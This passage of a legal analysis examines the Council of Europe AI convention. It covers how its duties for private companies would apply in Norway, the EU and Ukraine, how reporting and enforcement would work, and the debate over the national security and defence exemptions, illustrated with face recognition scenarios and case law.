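Norway would need measures on all the subjects in Chapters II to VI. These would have to protect applicants from discrimination and safeguard their personal data. Because a ranking can significantly affect an applicant's rights, Norway would also have to ensure that the system is documented, that rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision, and that they have a way to complain. It would also have to ensure risk management under Article 16. Norway could rely on existing equality and data protection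 law for much of this. The applicant would have to bring any claim against the firm under Norwegian law.

**The European Union** would have the same duties but carry them out mainly through the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delayed high-risk rules cover AI used in employment. Once they apply, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, check its training data and design it so that people can oversee it. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant would depend mostly on the GDPR and equal treatment law.

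Ukraine would have to assess and address the risks of such tools, but could decide which problems to tackle and how. It might rely on its existing discrimination law and add a voluntary code for recruitment software. If the firm refused to sign the code, the convention's provisions on information and complaints would not help the applicant, because Ukraine has not undertaken to apply Chapter IV to private actors. The applicant could still use any rights available under Ukrainian law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

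### Reporting and enforcement

Ukraine would eventually have to provide the details its declaration omits. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done under both subparagraphs. The Conference, which consists of the Parties' representatives, decides the format of the reports.

The Conference can identify problems, consider the effects of declarations and recommend how to interpret the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, although the drafters expect Parties to take them into account in good faith. The convention gives the Conference no power to fine a Party, overrule a declaration or decide a job applicant's complaint. If two Parties disagree about the convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Conference can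 only help them reach one.

Enforcement against companies therefore takes place at the national level. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism, with adequate powers and expertise, to oversee compliance with the convention. The Explanatory Report allows a Party to place this oversight inside a government body if the body is functionally independent.

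The Conference's voting rules could also affect how closely it examines the EU. The Commission states in the memorandum published by EU Monitor that the EU will seek 27 votes, one for each member state. If the other 20 signatories all ratified and had one vote each, the EU could outvote them on any question decided by simple majority, including whether the AI Act adequately carries out the convention. However, the Parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so any of them could object.

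### Criticism and replies

PACE's "significant loophole" criticism drew on a Council of Europe committee report by Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who had followed the negotiations. She argued that an "à la carte" system makes the treaty's obligations hard to predict. The committee's draft opinion added that private companies develop and run many AI systems, and that states already have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred a treaty that covered public bodies and private companies equally, but could have accepted one that applied to companies by default and let states opt out under strict conditions.

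She proposed no amendment to the clause because she thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiations. Instead, her committee urged Council of Europe members to apply Chapters II to VI to companies when they ratify the convention. She regarded the reporting duty as compensation for the unequal scope. In *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called on the Committee of Ministers to adopt PACE's recommendations before adopting the convention. Even if the ministers had accepted the amendments in her committee's draft, the clause on companies would have remained.

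The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, took part in the negotiations as a member of the EU delegation. In a March 2024 statement that Ævarsdóttir quotes, it warned that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the convention differently. It also opposed limiting the convention to public authorities and those acting for them. The final text does not include that limit, but the first three declarations already differ, as the Supervisor predicted.

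Babická and Giacomin object that neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report makes clear what "other appropriate measures" can be. The objection is partly unfair, since the drafters give many examples of the forms measures can take. But the examples do not show how much protection a measure must provide, so it is hard to tell when a voluntary code is too weak. Babická and Giacomin urge other signatories to follow Norway.

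Supporters of the clause can reply that its flexibility brought in more states. All five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay out over this issue have signed, but none had ratified by October 2026, so the convention did not yet bind them to do anything about companies. The clause also lets each state decide how far to go. Campaigners had asked for something similar when they urged Washington to seek an exception for itself rather than have every other country give up safeguards.

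Ævarsdóttir hoped that reporting and peer pressure would bring progress over time. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who was disappointed by the text, pointed out that similar committees had helped turn the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions into global benchmarks. Those precedents show what the Conference might achieve, but its success will depend heavily on whether governments are willing to criticise one another.

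Stoyanova offers a more legal defence, arguing that subparagraph (b) creates positive obligations, which require a state to protect people from harm by others as well as to avoid harming them itself. These include preventive measures, so a state could not wait until a biased hiring tool had harmed someone before acting. The argument is persuasive for Council of Europe members because the European Convention on Human Rights imposes similar obligations on them. But this also means that much of the protection would exist without the AI treaty.

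She adds that the two methods are hard to tell apart. Paragraph 20 of the Explanatory Report supports her view, because it lets Parties satisfy any reference to "measures" in the convention by administrative means. A state that applies Chapters II to VI to companies may therefore use many of the same tools as a state that takes other measures. The remaining difference is that the chapters list subjects to cover. Norway would have to account for documentation, complaints and risk management in the private sector, while Ukraine could omit some of these if its other measures addressed the risks.

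## What do the national security and defence exemptions leave out?

The duties described so far, for both public authorities and companies, are subject to exemptions for national security and national defence. Article 3(2) of the convention covers security and Article 3(4) covers defence, and the two clauses have different effects.

| | Article 3(2): national security | Article 3(4): national defence |
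|---|---|---|
| Effect | A Party "shall not be required" to apply the convention | The subject is outside the convention |
| What it covers | Lifecycle activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | "Matters relating to national defence" |
| Limits in the clause | Activities should comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions | None |

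Because Article 3(2) only removes an obligation, a government can still choose to apply the convention to its security services. Norway, for example, could require its intelligence agency to document the risks of its AI systems and later drop the rule without breaching the convention. If it made the same rule for its army, it would be acting only under Norwegian law.

A Party does not have to announce that it is relying on the national security exemption in Article 3(2), although it must declare how it will address the AI activities of companies. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, adds that the duty to report to the Conference of the Parties does not cover this exemption.

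The drafters took the defence wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty. The Statute cannot explain the national security exemption because, as Ævarsdóttir points out, the organisation's powers over national security are not limited. It may not fully explain the defence exemption either. Babická and Giacomin read the Statute as barring the organisation from matters such as military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations, but not limiting its powers over human rights. On that reading, the convention could have covered military AI's effects on human rights.

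It is unclear what happens if a Party ignores the limits in Article 3(2). Suppose a security service uses AI to profile a religious minority, in breach of human rights law. If the words "with the understanding that" set a condition, the exemption no longer applies and the Party breaches the convention as well as human rights law. If they only record an expectation, the Party breaches only human rights law. The second reading fits the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report better, because paragraph 32 says that security activities must comply with international law but makes the exemption depend only on whether those activities relate to national security.

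The reference to democracy is also narrow. It protects the Party's own institutions, so it would not cover a secret AI campaign to influence another country's election. Only international law would limit such a campaign.

### Purpose, dual use and police work

Paragraph 32 applies the security exemption "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the activity. A state therefore need not apply the convention to a private firm that builds a surveillance tool for its intelligence service, although contractors in ordinary public services are covered. By the same logic, the intelligence service has no general exemption. The convention would normally apply if the service used AI to check its staff's travel expenses, but not if it used AI to look for foreign spies among its staff.

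The same paragraph keeps dual-use systems within the convention insofar as their intended uses include purposes unrelated to national security. If an immigration office and a counter-intelligence unit shared a translation system, for instance, the state would have to apply the convention to the immigration office's use but not to the counter-intelligence unit's.

Paragraph 36, on defence, is much shorter. The drafters explain where the wording comes from and add that international law still covers military AI, but they give no rule for dual-use systems. A civilian use is presumably not a matter of national defence, so the Convention should cover it. A system's military history is harder to deal with. Babická and Giacomin note that technology often starts in the military and finds civilian uses later, sometimes unexpectedly.

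If an army trains an image recognition model and later passes it to the border police, the convention covers the police's use but leaves unclear whether the state must also examine how the army trained the model. The drafters expected research systems that are released to comply in their design, but they stated no similar expectation for military systems. Article 16(2) calls for testing before "first use" and after significant changes, so a government might argue that the first use was military and that no test is due. The rest of Article 16 would still require the government to manage the risks of the new use.

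Under paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the convention covers police work, including work on "threats to public security", as long as national security interests are not at stake. Neither the treaty nor the report defines national security or explains how it differs from public security.

### One face recognition system, three uses

Suppose that a police force in a Party uses software that compares faces in camera footage with a database of photographs.

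Suppose a police officer uses an AI system to search for a man who stole a bicycle. This is ordinary law enforcement, and the convention applies in full. The state must have measures for transparency and oversight, and a framework for managing the system's risks. If the system wrongly identifies a passer-by and the police arrest him, he needs a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision.

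The same officer then searches for a woman whom the police suspect of planning to bomb a railway station. Planning a bombing is a crime and a threat to public security, which suggests that the Convention covers the search. But a government could plausibly say that national security is at stake, which would exempt it. The text doesn't clearly support either treating all terrorism as a matter of national security or distinguishing a lone attacker from a group that a foreign state directs. An investigation can also come to involve national security partway through, for example if the stolen bicycle turns out to belong to a spy.

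Even if the terrorism search is exempt, the software is still dual-use because the police also use it to investigate thefts, so they must manage and document its risks. A terrorism suspect may benefit from that work, but she could lose the protections that depend on the particular search, such as information about how the software identified her and a way to complain about it under the convention.

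An intelligence service that uses its own system to follow suspected foreign agents is clearly exempt. If the system has no other purpose, the convention does not require the state to assess its risks, keep records or have an independent body supervise it.

The position is less clear if the service passes a match to the police, who use it to prosecute someone for drug dealing. The prosecution is ordinary law enforcement, but the search that led to it was exempt. The information that Article 14 requires for contesting a decision might include details of the secret search, and the text does not settle whether that requirement or the exemption prevails.

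### Who decides

Neither the convention nor the Explanatory Report names anyone to decide whether national security is at stake. The drafters left out the December 2023 proposal that would have let each Party determine which measures were necessary, which weakens a government's case that its own view is conclusive. But the convention gives no international body the power to overrule the government.

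The agency that runs the search will probably make the first decision. Domestic law largely determines whether a court or the national oversight body can review that decision. There is a good argument that Article 26 requires some review, because an oversight body cannot tell which duties apply if it has to accept every national security claim.

Governments have a reason to claim these exemptions broadly. In *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, ECNL reports that its review of case law found the definition of national security "easily stretched". It concludes that states invoke national security to keep AI away from regulators, particularly in surveillance and counter-terrorism. ECNL campaigns against the exemptions, but its concern is supported by the fact that the convention does not define national security. ECNL also finds a similar exemption in the AI Act,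 so the Act does not fill this gap inside the EU.

### The objections

Eleven organisations, including Access Now, Fair Trials and the European consumer group BEUC, opposed any exemption for security or defence in a statement of 4 July 2023 (Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023)). They argued that limiting the convention's scope went against the negotiators' mandate and CAHAI's recommendations. This argument is weak on defence, because CAHAI had excluded it, and uncertain on national security, because CAHAI had not settled whether to include it.

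The European Convention on Human Rights already allows states to restrict certain rights for national security, provided that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (September 2023), a paper by the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, proposes that the AI treaty either use the same test or leave national security out, so that national courts would weigh it under existing human rights law. Seven other observers at the negotiations endorsed the paper, according to ECNL.

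As the talks ended, AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024) repeated the objection, saying that nothing justified "the unconditional waiving" of the usual safeguards. That description fits the final defence clause better than the security clause, which at least refers to human rights law. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights also wanted any exemption to be based on law, necessary and proportionate.

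The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), whose members are official human rights bodies, told the final plenary on 14 March 2024 that the exemption was a gap in human rights protection. In the statement, which Ævarsdóttir reproduces, the network warned that AI used for surveillance, data collection and decisions about supposed threats could affect privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and protection from discrimination.

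A month later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) proposed specific changes in *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). It wanted to delete Article 3(4) and put security and defence under one rule. A Party could "restrict the application" of the convention if the AI activities were necessary to protect either interest and complied with international law. The present clause requires only that activities be "related to" security. Under the amendment, police in the terrorism case would have had to show that they needed face recognition to find the suspect.

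Ævarsdóttir, who drafted the amendment, had been ready to compromise on companies but wrote that she could not accept a full exemption for national security. She pointed out that the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty covers national security, with some exceptions. That treaty is good evidence that governments can negotiate binding rules on national security.

Her wording had a weakness, however, because it required the AI activity to be necessary but not the restriction. Police who needed face recognition to find a bomber could have stopped documenting its use, even if keeping records would have done no harm. CINGO's test would have been stricter, because it applied to the restriction itself. The ministers adopted neither version, and the convention kept both exemptions.

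Babická and Giacomin expect some states to use national security as an excuse to avoid their human rights obligations, even though Article 3(2) refers to those obligations. They contrast the exemption with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which weighs security against the right at stake in each case, although they concede that the court has not always been consistent. They also worry that the defence clause leaves autonomous weapons outside the Convention. They quote Article 3(2) as referring to "national interests", omitting the word "security", which makes the exemption look much wider than it is.

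### Do other human rights treaties fill the gap?

Defenders of the exemptions can reply that other human rights law still applies. Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report supports them, because the drafters did not intend the convention to create new human rights. Under Article 21, nothing in the convention limits rights that people have under other treaties or national law. On this view, an exempt intelligence service avoids some administrative duties but is still bound by existing human rights law.

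Czechia made a similar point in February 2025, when the Council of Europe was preparing guidance on AI for officials. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), it objected that the draft seemed to treat security like defence and research. It asked for an extra sentence so that readers would not think authorities had "a free hand". The finished guide, the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), confirms in its introduction that European human rights standards apply even in areas the AI convention does not cover.

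These standards are demanding. Surveillance by police or security services generally interferes with private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and according to the handbook's section on privacy, secret surveillance is lawful only where strictly necessary. The court can also apply such rules to AI without a special treaty. *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, discusses *Glukhin v. Russia*, the court's first judgment on face recognition. The authorities had used the technology against Mr Glukhin, who had held a solo demonstration in the Moscow underground. In July 2023 the court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

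The judgment shows that a victim can win, but it came after the harm. The AI convention's main contribution is a set of duties that apply earlier, and the exemptions remove several of them:

- measures for transparency and oversight suited to the risks (Article 8)
- documentation, and information for the people affected (Article 14)
- a framework for assessing, monitoring and reducing risks, with testing where appropriate (Article 16)
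- an independent body to oversee compliance with the convention (Article 26)

European human rights law may require similar safeguards in a particular case. For example, a surveillance power may be unlawful without independent supervision. But a court has to derive such requirements from general rights, while the convention lists them in advance. Losing the convention's safeguards matters most when surveillance is secret, because people rarely complain about searches they don't know about, and poor records make a complaint harder to prove.

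The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original case for a treaty. Stoyanova notes that CAHAI saw a legal gap because existing rights were so general that they were difficult to interpret for AI. If those rights were too vague for welfare or policing, they are unlikely to be precise enough for intelligence work. However, she finds that the convention does little to make them more concrete, so the exemptions remove useful procedures more than precise legal limits.

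CINGO draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of new rights. In recommendations that Ævarsdóttir summarises, it argued that a treaty which only adapts existing rights to AI needs no special exemption for security. This argument is persuasive for the rights but less so for the new procedures, since a government might reasonably want to keep some records and risk assessments secret. Allowing governments to restrict particular duties would have met that concern without exempting the whole field of security.

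ECNL, which helped shape the handbook's chapter on law enforcement and public security, calls the handbook the first policy framework to address the "national security loophole". The handbook gives officials practical advice, but as guidance it cannot replace the duties missing from the treaty.

The reply is much weaker outside Europe, because the five non-European signatories are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court has no jurisdiction over them. CINGO raised this problem a year before the treaty opened for signature. Article 3(2) refers only to "applicable" international law, which means the obligations each Party already has. Other treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also limit what states may do in the name of security, but they do not give everyone access to an international court.

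If Norway and Japan both ratified the convention, people in the two countries would therefore have different protection under the same clause. Someone in Norway whom an intelligence service wrongly identified could take the case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national remedies. Someone in Japan could rely on Japanese law and the Covenant, but could not take the complaint to an international court.
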